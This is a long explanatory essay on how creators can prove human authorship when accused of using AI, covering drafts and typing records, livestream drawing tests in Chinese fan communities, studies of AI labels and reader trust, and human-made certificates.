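The foundation ran no AI detectors. Farook, its director-general, said that such tools cannot provide conclusive evidence by themselves, and that using them on unpublished work raised concerns about ownership and consent. The second reason is weaker for the winning stories, because Granta had already put them online.

Nazir later became the overall winner. Granta ended the partnership after more than a decade. The foundation's statement mentions only a "change in editorial policy" at the magazine.

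The foundation had an interest in reaching this conclusion. Its own readers had chosen these stories from more than 7,800, and at least seven people had read each winner, so a finding of AI use would have embarrassed it. In its statement, the foundation did not describe what the drafts contained or say whether anyone had checked that the time stamps were genuine, so readers who suspected the story did not have enough detail to see why the foundation disagreed with them.

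Nazir and Mertens faced similar accusations, and both offered drafts and notes as evidence. The foundation took a month, treated the drafts as the main evidence and did not use detectors. O'Keefe took about a day and, although she had the drafts, gave more weight to Pangram. The drafts may also have differed in quality, but neither the foundation nor O'Keefe has described them in enough detail to compare.

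### What drafts can prove

Many writers were outraged that a detector's score could outweigh eleven drafts. Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, argues in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (2026) that the drafts should not have reassured anyone. She thinks people who make this complaint imagine a writer typing one request into ChatGPT and submitting the result, which would leave no drafts to show.

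Other writers upload an unfinished manuscript, a plot outline and character notes to a chatbot, then ask it over many conversations to repair a plot hole, improve the ending or fix the pacing. Each round produces a new draft, so these writers have plenty of evidence of their process, much of it genuine. Friedman thinks the notes and early drafts also make the AI more useful, because they give it more material. She concludes that writers gain little by making an extra effort to keep a record.

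The literary agent Kate McKean takes nearly the opposite view, though not in reply to Friedman. In *Are Agents Running Your Work Through Pangram?*, McKean (2026) tells worried authors that anyone who writes on a computer already has proof in "time stamps and version history and keyboard logging". She says they need only avoid using AI. The Commonwealth Foundation's review also relied on the kind of material that Friedman distrusts.

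Part of the disagreement disappears once the accusation is precise. Drafts that change gradually over months are good evidence against the claim that a chatbot produced a whole novel in an afternoon, but poor evidence against the claim that AI rewrote one chapter.

How much drafts should change anyone's mind also depends on how many AI users could produce them:

new odds of AI use = old odds × (share of AI users with drafts ÷ share of other authors with drafts)

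Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of authors who avoid AI can produce a full set of drafts, as can 60% of those who use it. If a detector's result has already raised the probability of AI use to 90%, the odds that the author used AI are 9 to 1. Producing drafts multiplies those odds by two thirds, to 6 to 1, or 86%. Failing to produce them quadruples the odds to 36 to 1, or 97%, because 40% of AI users lack drafts but only 10% of other authors do. In this example, lacking drafts hurts an author more than having them helps, so authors have a reason to keep them even if Friedman is right.

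But this only takes into account that drafts exist. Friedman herself mentions that early versions of Orélien's manuscript may have hurt his case, because Boréal found evidence of AI in them. If examining drafts closely can turn up evidence against an author, finding nothing must count at least slightly in the author's favour. Suppose reviewers find nothing suspicious in 95% of drafts by authors who avoided AI and in 30% of drafts by those who used it. A clean result would cut the odds of AI use from 6 to 1 to about 1.9 to 1, a probability of 65%. "Little to nothing" is therefore too strong for drafts that someone has studied.

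A useful examination would start with the passages that the detector flagged and trace them back through the drafts. A paragraph that grew from a clumsy sentence by small changes looks like human revision, although a patient user of AI could produce the same pattern. If a paragraph is already complete and polished when it first appears, that needs an explanation, but the author may just have written it in a notebook first. Reviewers could also run the detector on each draft. If the early drafts pass and the ninth does not, they would know where to ask questions. O'Keefe's letter mentions no such comparison.

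### Time stamps, typing records and layer files

These records differ in what they show and how easy they are to fake. A file's time stamp shows when a computer recorded a change, but the owner can reset the computer's clock, and copying or converting a file may give an old text a new date. A copy held by someone else, such as an email to a friend or an entry in an online service's history, is much harder to backdate. Falade's WhatsApp messages have this advantage if the recipients still have them, but messages about a plot do not show who wrote the sentences.

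Version history, which online word processors save automatically, shows how a text grew. If 3,000 words appear at once, the author pasted them, perhaps from a chatbot or from another of their own files. A full typing record also includes every keystroke, pause and deletion. It can show that a person typed the words but not where they came from, since the author may have been copying them from another screen.

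Faking such a record takes little effort compared with what is at stake. At 40 words a minute, someone could retype a 90,000-word novel in under 38 hours. The steady typing and lack of revision would probably look like copying, but a careful cheat could add pauses and false starts, and software could imitate them. Typing records are therefore more useful as evidence for honest authors who have them than as a test that everyone must pass. People who write by hand, dictate, or paste in text from another program would fail that test despite doing nothing wrong.

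Illustrators can offer layer files, which store a digital picture's sketch, line work and colours separately. In November, the publisher Tor withdrew the cover of Ilona Andrews's *This Crown Will Not Rule Me* after confirming that it contained generative AI, according to Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026). Two artists had raised concerns in Instagram comments. Both the author's contract and the art contract had banned AI. Andrews now plans to ask for the project files of all commissioned art, so illustrators would have to supply this evidence when they deliver their work, rather than only after an accusation.

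### Drawing live for a stake

Some communities of artists no longer trust recordings or layer files, because people can use AI to fake those too. In Chinese online communities where fans pay artists to draw anime-style characters, members have developed a test called an AI duidu, a bet in which the accused artist draws live on camera. *But Can You Draw It Live?* describes how these bets work, based on interviews with 17 people who had taken part.

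Eleven of the 17 participants had been accusers, five had been intermediaries, who oversee the test and hold the money, and only three were accused artists. Two had been both accuser and intermediary. All were women aged 18 to 32, and the researchers found them through posts about duidus on the social network Xiaohongshu. They had taken part in 20 duidus in total, assuming no two people described the same one. Accusers won ten, eight fell through and two were still under way. None ended in the artist's favour, so the study contains no account from an artist who was cleared.

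The first stage, accusation, begins when someone notices what looks like a machine's mistake, such as a chain that breaks off or an extra finger, or sees that a picture does not match the artist's earlier work. Most people say nothing, partly because they fear the artist's fans. Others raise their suspicions with friends and then in public, and the quarrel grows, especially if the artist answers rudely. Either side can propose a duidu, and accused artists do so surprisingly often. Some artists first post a video of themselves at work, but this can backfire. One accuser dismissed such a video because it began with finished line work rather than a rough draft.

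In the second stage, the two sides agree on rules, a stake and an intermediary. The stake is usually two or three times the artist's normal price, though it may be a public apology. The earliest duidus involved no money, but participants added it because artists sometimes disappeared before drawing, and because a wrongly accused artist deserved compensation. Agreements range from written contracts to nothing at all, and the rules can change during the drawing or after the result. One artist thought she only needed to finish a drawing by hand, and learned after losing that this had never been the rule.

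The third stage is the livestream. The accuser chooses a subject that resembles the disputed picture, and often reveals it only after the stream begins so that the artist cannot prepare an AI image in advance. Some streams show only the artist's screen, while stricter ones add a second camera on the artist's hands and desk. Audiences range from three or four people to several thousand. Streams now normally last two hours, partly because earlier ones ran too long, sometimes overnight.

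Finally, the community votes on whether the artist used AI in the original picture. Voters usually have to show that they are recognised artists or have paid for enough commissions. They compare the two pictures and look at how the artist drafts, corrects and chooses colours. The intermediary then pays the winner and publishes the result. In one case, 157 of 202 voters (78%) decided that the artist had used AI. In another, where each side had staked 800 yuan, 252 of 287 (88%) decided the same.

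### From the picture to the person

In a duidu, voters cannot see how the disputed picture was made, so they watch the artist make a different one on a livestream. The reasoning is that an artist who can draw like this could have drawn the disputed picture, and therefore did. The livestream is evidence only that the artist can draw like this.

A drawing test works best when an artist plainly lacks the skill to produce the disputed picture. It works badly on skilled artists, who could pass whether or not they had used AI to save time. One participant recalled a well-known artist who could clearly draw at the level of the disputed image, but many people still believed the artist had retouched it with AI. Artists can also cheat by hiring a stand-in or keeping a reference image out of view. One accuser discovered that the person negotiating with her was a spokesperson for someone else.

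Honest artists can also fail the test. One of the accused drew for four hours after a full day's work while viewers mocked her, and was only partly satisfied with the result. In another case, toilet breaks were limited to five minutes. Some artists leave lines they would normally correct, because a correction might look suspicious. People who work slowly, or set a picture aside and return to it, are also at a disadvantage, though neither habit has anything to do with AI.

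Nobody knows how often the votes are right, because nobody independently knows how the artists made the original pictures. One participant estimated that "maybe ten or twenty" artists had ever cleared themselves. Another suggested that accusers win because they rarely challenge an artist whose work has no visible problems. That may be true, but the voters also know that the artist has been accused. Accusers sometimes moderate the comments during the stream, and an accuser or intermediary may mute viewers who disagree. To measure the error rate, researchers would need artists to submit pictures with known origins and then draw for voters who did not know those origins.

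Most participants defended the practice anyway. They saw it mainly as a deterrent, and one called it "a filter". They also saw few alternatives, since commission platforms typically check a finished picture and a few process images.

The harm to artists is mostly to their reputation. Those who lose a duidu may be blacklisted, lose commissions, or lose their certification on a platform after mass complaints. Of the three accused artists in the study, two lost. The third was harassed online after her duidu collapsed and went to the police, who opened a case for insult. One participant warned that public accusations could do serious harm in a community with many members under eighteen. The community has ways to punish artists it considers guilty but hardly any to restore the reputation of those it has wronged.

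The effects reach artists whom nobody has accused. Participants described keeping archives of sketches, project files and recordings in case they need them. A sudden change of style can attract suspicion, so artists have a reason to keep their familiar style even if they would like to try another.

Writers have no real equivalent of the livestream, because nobody can write a novel in two hours while strangers watch. Instead, conversation shifts attention from the work to the person, as a livestream does. The Commonwealth Foundation asked its winners about their creative process, O'Keefe asked Mertens about AI before signing her, and Falade's agents lost confidence partly because his answers changed. An interview can expose someone who barely knows their own book, but not an author who invented the story, directed a chatbot scene by scene and can discuss every choice.

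### Who has to prove what

In all these procedures, most of the burden falls on the creator, who has to prove that something did not happen. People often take an accused artist's withdrawal from a duidu as indirect confirmation of the accusation, although one accuser pointed out that plenty of artists are socially anxious. Similarly, Orélien may have stopped gathering evidence because he had nothing to show, or only because he was tired of trying.

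It is also unclear what an accused author has to disprove. O'Keefe's agency allows AI for background research. McKean allows research and ordinary spelling checks too, but counts asking a chatbot for feedback on a draft as using AI to write a book, and rejects anyone who says they have used it. Amazon would not require an author who asked for such feedback to report anything. An honest "no" under one definition can therefore be a lie under another. Friedman suggests that an editor who sees a worrying result should say so and ask how the author used AI, which is easier to answer truthfully than whether they did. She adds that some agents and publishers no longer take writers at their word. They have some reason not to, since Entangled Text reports that Coral Hart, who says she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025, openly advises authors not to disclose their AI use.

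The people who decide usually have less to lose from a false alarm than the author does. The previous section set the threshold for acting at k ÷ (k + 1), where k is how many times worse a false accusation is than a miss. For an author whose career depends on the decision, k is very large. But an agent has other clients and needs publishers to trust her, so dropping an innocent author might seem only half as bad to her as selling an AI-written book. Her threshold would then be 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 33%, and a flag from a good detector could easily raise the probability of AI authorship above that. O'Keefe said she acted out of "an abundance of caution", which describes a low threshold.

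An unproved suspicion was enough against Falade and Mertens partly because their books had not yet come out, their agents could withdraw them at once, and the agents' own standing with publishers was at risk. Agents can also turn away a writer who is not yet a client without giving a reason. McKean says that if she suspected such a writer's manuscript, she would reject it, since it is "not my job to prove it". If she suspected a current client, she would reread the book and talk to them, without using a detector. Suspicion may therefore do an author the least harm after someone has come to know them and their work.

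The institutions that stood by their authors had already committed themselves publicly. The Commonwealth Foundation had announced its regional winners and Boréal had a bestseller in the shops, so both had to explain any change of mind. Both looked for evidence beyond a detector's result, but they reached opposite conclusions. Boréal's support lasted about a month and ended when it found something in Orélien's files, which suggests that it was not just protecting its sales.

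A court could in principle force both sides to produce their evidence. No author or writers' organisation seems to have brought such a case, according to Friedman, though Mertens still might. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and an author who sues would have to open years of files and messages to the other side.

Accusers seldom risk anything. The account that posted Orélien's Pangram result was pseudonymous, and the publisher that tested Mertens's manuscript has not put its name to the accusation. The duidu is harsh on artists, but it is the only procedure here in which a false accuser can expect a penalty, provided the voters recognise the accusation as false.

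## Whether labels and human-made certificates restore trust

Labels are meant to prevent disputes over AI authorship. If every AI-made story carried a truthful label from the start, readers would not need to guess, and a writer whose story had no label would not need to prove that AI did not write it. A "human-made" certificate instead marks the works that AI did not make.

Labels and human-made certificates depend on creators telling the truth and on readers knowing what the words mean. Researchers have learned much more about readers than about creators.

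### How readers understand "AI-generated"

In an early test, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed 1,976 Americans sixteen news headlines each. Half were true, and ChatGPT had written half. On a scale from 1 to 6, some participants rated the headlines' accuracy and the rest rated their own willingness to share them.

Labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered their combined ratings for accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, or about 0.16 points on the six-point scale. In the simplest comparison, perceived accuracy fell by 0.21 points, while the fall in willingness to share was small enough to be due to chance. The label "False" lowered ratings by 9.33 percentage points, so people did not treat "AI-generated" as meaning "untrue". But the AI label lowered ratings about as much for true headlines as for false ones,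 and had a similar effect on headlines by human journalists that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled.

A second experiment, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, tested what readers thought the label meant. Some participants received a definition before they saw the headlines.

| What participants learned about "AI-generated" | Change in ratings, compared with no label |
|---|---|
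| No definition | −0.10 |
| A journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style | No significant change |
| AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources | No significant change |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |

When labels came without a definition, people reacted as if AI had done everything. A journalist who used a chatbot to tidy a paragraph would therefore lose as much credibility as a website written entirely by AI, unless someone explained the difference.

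An explanation may help novelists less than journalists. Readers of a headline mainly want to know whether it is true, and a journalist's involvement reassures them, but readers of fiction seem to want something else from the author. In Raj and colleagues' experiments, saying only that a person had used AI did not shrink the penalty. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust still fell when people said that AI had merely proofread the work.

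Later experiments confirm that an AI label affects what people think of a text, but not always how the text affects their views. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found the same drop in perceived accuracy with a new sample. The label also made people less interested in the policy they were reading about, but had no significant effect on their support for it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message was about equally persuasive whether it was attributed to an expert AI, attributed to a human expert, or left unlabeled.

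### Labels that give more detail

A label that gives the percentage of AI involvement seems clearly better than a one-word label. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, 261 Japanese participants read short texts, including passages from novels and a prose poem, and rated each text's author. They were then told that a specific percentage of the text, from 0% to 100%, had been "generated or edited by AI", saw the supposed AI sentences highlighted, and rated the author again. GPT-4o had written every text and the percentages were invented, so differences in the writing could not explain the results.

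The higher the percentage, the lower participants rated the author's trustworthiness, competence, likability and care for the reader. Their comments suggest that they distinguished between AI helping the author and AI replacing the author. Of the 183 comments that described the AI use as appropriate or merely helpful, 68% were about texts with a percentage below 50%. Of the 103 complaints about laziness or lack of effort, 75% were about texts with a percentage of 50% or more.

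This does not mean that 50% is a safe limit, because the researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings, which cannot reveal a threshold. The purpose of the text also mattered. One participant trusted the writer of an apology less after learning that AI had contributed only 10% of it, about two sentences. The wording is also still ambiguous. "30% generated or edited" could mean that AI wrote six of twenty sentences or that it only corrected the commas in six.

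Diagrams of the creative process can also mislead readers. In *More Human or More AI?*, Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of showing how journalists and AI had shared the work on a news article. The 32 participants learned least from a written statement and most from a chatbot they could question. The other two methods were timelines. The one organised by role made AI's part look larger in articles that were mainly human work, while the one organised by task made the human part look larger in articles that were mainly AI work. An author could therefore choose whichever accurate timeline made their own part look larger.

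Creators worry about being grouped with people who automate everything. One creator interviewed for *Unspectacular Feed* had used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout. The creator did not disclose this because it seemed minor, and feared that viewers would see an AI label, assume that AI had made the whole post and scroll past. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their pictures. The new wording is harder to call false only because it is less specific.

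### What people make of unlabelled work

Labeling some works may also change what people believe about unlabeled ones. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email and to give their impression of the sender. Some learned that the sender had written it, some that AI had written it, and some that they could not know which. The rest received no information about AI.

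If people allowed for uncertainty, their impression should be an average:

impression = (chance of a human writer × impression of a known human writer) + (chance of AI × impression of a known AI user)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate a sender 6 out of 7 for writing a message and 4 for having AI write it. If they think there is a 30% chance that AI wrote it, they should rate the sender 5.4. In the experiment, people who were told nothing about AI judged the sender almost exactly as if they knew a human had written the message. Even those who had just been reminded that AI might have written it formed overly positive impressions. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

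In related research summarised by the University of Michigan, heavy users of AI were just as likely as other people to assume that a person had written an unlabelled message, though they penalised known AI users slightly less.

Voluntary labels penalize authors who disclose their use of AI but not those who stay silent. Michigan Ross notes that a compulsory rule, such as the US Congress has considered, could expose creative work to the same bias against anything labeled as AI-made. If nobody enforced the rule, dishonest authors would gain more from omitting the label as readers came to rely on it.

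How far readers should rely on the absence of a label depends on how many AI works carry one. If b is the share of all works that are AI-made and d is the share of those that have a label, then:

share of unlabelled works that are AI-made = b(1 − d) ÷ (1 − bd)

If 40% of works are AI-made and half of those AI works have labels, 25% of the unlabelled works are AI-made. If 90% of the AI works have labels, the share falls to 6%. Labels should therefore make readers slower to accuse the author of an unlabelled work. The reader in the earlier examples, who suspects 60% of AI works and 30% of human ones, would be right in 57% of accusations if no works had labels. If half the AI works had labels, the reader would be right in only 40% of accusations against unlabelled works.

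Experiments have produced mixed results on whether labelling some items makes people trust unlabelled ones more. Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect of AI labels on the unlabelled headlines beside them. But research on fact-checking has found an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make the others more believable. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain to participants how the warnings work.

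Höltervennhoff and colleagues found something similar with pictures. They asked 1,354 participants to judge whether the claims in news posts were true. Both true and false claims appeared with either photographs or AI images. Labels on the AI images helped people reject false claims slightly more often, 84.9% of the time instead of 82.1%. But the labels also made people doubt true claims that came with a labelled image, and believe more of the false claims that came with an ordinary photograph. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

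The participants seem to have used the label as a quick way to judge truth, which it was never meant to be. Both studies used photographs and headlines, so their results may not apply well to stories and paintings, which don't have to be true. But the same habit could lead readers to treat a missing AI label as a sign of quality or sincerity.

Even accurate labels did not end suspicion. In one group, every AI image was labelled and no photograph was. Yet 67% of that group thought they had seen unlabelled AI images, and 49% thought some human-made images had been wrongly labelled. The questions may have suggested these answers, since they asked directly about mistakes. About three quarters of participants said they wanted AI labels on social media, but an artist whose work correctly has no label still cannot count on being believed.

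### The replicant effect

Labels also make it obvious that human and AI work appear together. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) coined the term "replicant effect" in *AI-Mediated Communication*, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. They ran three experiments with profiles that Airbnb hosts had written themselves.

In the first study, 389 participants rated ten hosts. Half thought that the hosts had written their own profiles, and half that an AI system had written them all. Both groups gave the hosts an average of 66.64 out of 100 for trustworthiness, so believing that AI had written every profile did not lower trust.

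In the second experiment, participants learned that AI had written some of the profiles but not which ones. The more strongly they suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted its host. This might only mean that untrustworthy profiles seem more artificial, so the researchers designed a third experiment to find out.

The researchers first found fifteen profiles that people tended to think were AI-written and fifteen that they tended to think were human-written. They then showed 208 new participants a selection of both. Participants who thought hosts had written all the profiles trusted the AI-like ones slightly more than the others. The table shows how much this difference in trust changed, on the 100-point scale, when participants thought some profiles were written by AI and others by hosts.

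| What participants knew or did | Change in trust in hosts with AI-like profiles |
|---|---|
| No labels | −3.1 |
| Labels showing which profiles were supposedly AI-written | −4.4 |
| No labels, but participants first guessed who wrote each profile | −5.0 |

In the third experiment, trust fell at least as much when labels removed the need to guess who wrote a profile. This is evidence against the common explanation that the distrust arises because readers have to guess. Jakesch and colleagues suggest instead that a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles draws attention to the source. Using AI distinguishes nobody if every host does it, but it starts to look like a choice if only some do. Participants had opinions about that choice, and one wrote that AI profiles were "handy, but also a bit lazy" and wondered what else the host would be lazy about.

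If this is right, labels cannot eliminate the replicant effect and may strengthen it. They can still protect honest human writers by shifting distrust to the people who used AI. But in a market that mixes human and AI work, people who disclose AI use are not trusted more for having removed the doubt.

Other researchers have repeatedly found part of the effect. Kadoma and colleagues list studies of chats, online dating and email in which people lost trust when they suspected AI or learned of it. There are exceptions, judging by the title of *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024). The more distinctive claim, that trust falls only when people see a mix of AI and human writing, has much less support. FORRT's database of repeated experiments lists one replication with a "mixed" outcome, under the entry *AI-Mediated Communication*. But the result quoted there is about accuracy,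 which the 2019 experiments did not measure, so the entry may have matched the wrong study.

Some of the evidence in earlier sections also fits the claim badly. Raj and colleagues showed each reader one piece of writing with one label, so no reader saw a mixture, yet the AI label lowered their ratings. Readers may have compared the piece with all the human writing they had read before. Fiction readers in 2023 could hardly imagine AI writing every story, whereas the participants in 2019 could imagine a website where AI routinely wrote every profile. A proper replication would tell some readers that a whole magazine was AI-written and others that half of it was, then compare their trust in the same authors.

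### The rules and who checks them

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the European Commission later proposed giving providers of existing AI systems more time to add the marks.

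The law requires less disclosure for art than for news. In an evidently artistic, fictional or satirical work, the creator of a deepfake need only disclose that the deepfake exists, in a way that does not spoil the work. The disclosure duty for text covers only text that informs the public about matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. Under this article, a publisher could therefore sell a wholly AI-written novel in Europe without telling readers that AI wrote it. Kusters and colleagues point out that audiences want to know about the AI anyway.

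National authorities enforce the Act, but in practice much of the labelling falls to online platforms. The platforms combine statements from users with technical signals such as Content Credentials, which are signed records of how someone made or edited a file. A screenshot removes such a record. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an audit in which researchers uploaded AI material to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube with standard signals still attached. Only 61% of the uploads received a label. Only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in sensitive subject areas had a label from the platform.

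Readers of books depend even more on the author's word. Amazon requires self-publishing authors to tell the company about AI-generated text, but not to tell readers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* calls disclosure on Amazon voluntary, which is how it looks to a customer. It also reports that none of the nearly 2,900 novels with substantial AI text in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study disclosed it to readers. Some authors may have told Amazon privately, and the detector may have misjudged a few novels.

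The Authors Guild's Human Authored mark identifies a book as written by a person. To use it, an author registers the book, declares that it meets the Guild's definition and signs a licence. The definition is clearer than most, but the evidence behind each mark is still the author's declaration. The licence gives the Guild a contract to enforce if someone later proves that declaration false.

Spotify's AI credits come from the artists' record labels and distributors, so a listener who sees no AI credit cannot tell whether the musicians used no AI or nobody submitted the information.

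Since January 2024, Valve, which runs the online video game shop Steam, has required developers to declare what they made with AI beforehand and what AI will generate while people play. Valve considers the answers when it reviews a game before release and shows much of the declaration on the game's page. This goes further than Amazon's rule because customers can read it. But a reviewer who plays the finished game can't be sure whether a person painted a background, so the developer's honesty matters here too.

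### What a human-made label is worth

Honest creators would have more reason to cooperate if a human-made label raised the value of their work. Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, found some support for this in six experiments with 2,965 people. Participants thought less of pictures labelled as AI-made, even when they said they could not tell the pictures from human art. They also saw more creativity in pictures labelled as human-made when comparing them with pictures labelled as AI-made.

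The gain came from a comparison, as the loss of trust did in the Airbnb experiments. A human-made label might therefore help most in a gallery that also sells openly labelled AI art, and much less where every picture has the same label. Human artists also benefit when AI users disclose what they do. If AI users hide it, the human picture hangs beside others that also pass as human, and its label creates less of a contrast.

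Readers may also respond to a human-made label itself. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, participants saw a figure of 0% when they were meant to believe that a person had written everything. Of the 90 evaluations with that figure, 58 included comments that the researchers classed as positive or neutral reactions to the absence of AI. Some participants said only that their opinion had not changed, but many admired the author more. One called a report's author "very intelligent, capable, and sincere", although GPT-4o had written the report.

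This seems to conflict with the advertising experiment, in which an employee with an excellent reputation gained nothing by avoiding AI. But these authors were strangers, so they had more to gain. The readers also learned the figure from the researchers rather than from the author, who would have had a reason to lie. If the source of the figure explains the different results, an independent certificate should help an author more than a personal denial, but nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

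There is little evidence that such admiration leads people to pay more. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work, but answering the survey did not require them to spend anything. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, even the people who said they would pay more for a human story did not clearly do so. The results on favourite pictures in *Beauty Is Human* include no purchases, so the paper treats any effect on the market for human art as a hypothesis. There seem to be no sales figures showing how much a human-made certificate adds to the price of a book or picture.

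A certificate that did raise prices would attract people who had no right to it. *Unspectacular Feed* draws on signalling theory, which distinguishes statements that anyone can make from signals that are costly to fake. A declaration is cheap to make, so its value depends on what happens to liars. A false claim pays on average unless:

chance of being caught × loss if caught > gain from the certificate

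If a false certificate earned an author an extra £1,000 and the chance of being caught was 5%, the penalty would have to exceed £20,000 to deter someone who cared only about money. Checking the drafts of a random sample of certified books, and running the books through a good AI detector, would raise the chance of being caught and so reduce the penalty needed. It would also expose honest authors to occasional false alarms, so they would need a way to appeal.

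Certificates can also harm human authors who do not have one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people wrote 60 of 100 books and AI wrote 40. If 60% of the human authors and 20% of the AI users obtain the certificate, 36 human books and 8 AI books carry it. The chance that a certified book is AI-made falls from 40% to 18%. But 24 human books and 32 AI books remain uncertified, so the chance that an uncertified book is AI-made rises to 57%. Readers would then have more reason to suspect an author who had never heard of the scheme, could not afford it or disliked having to prove their humanity.
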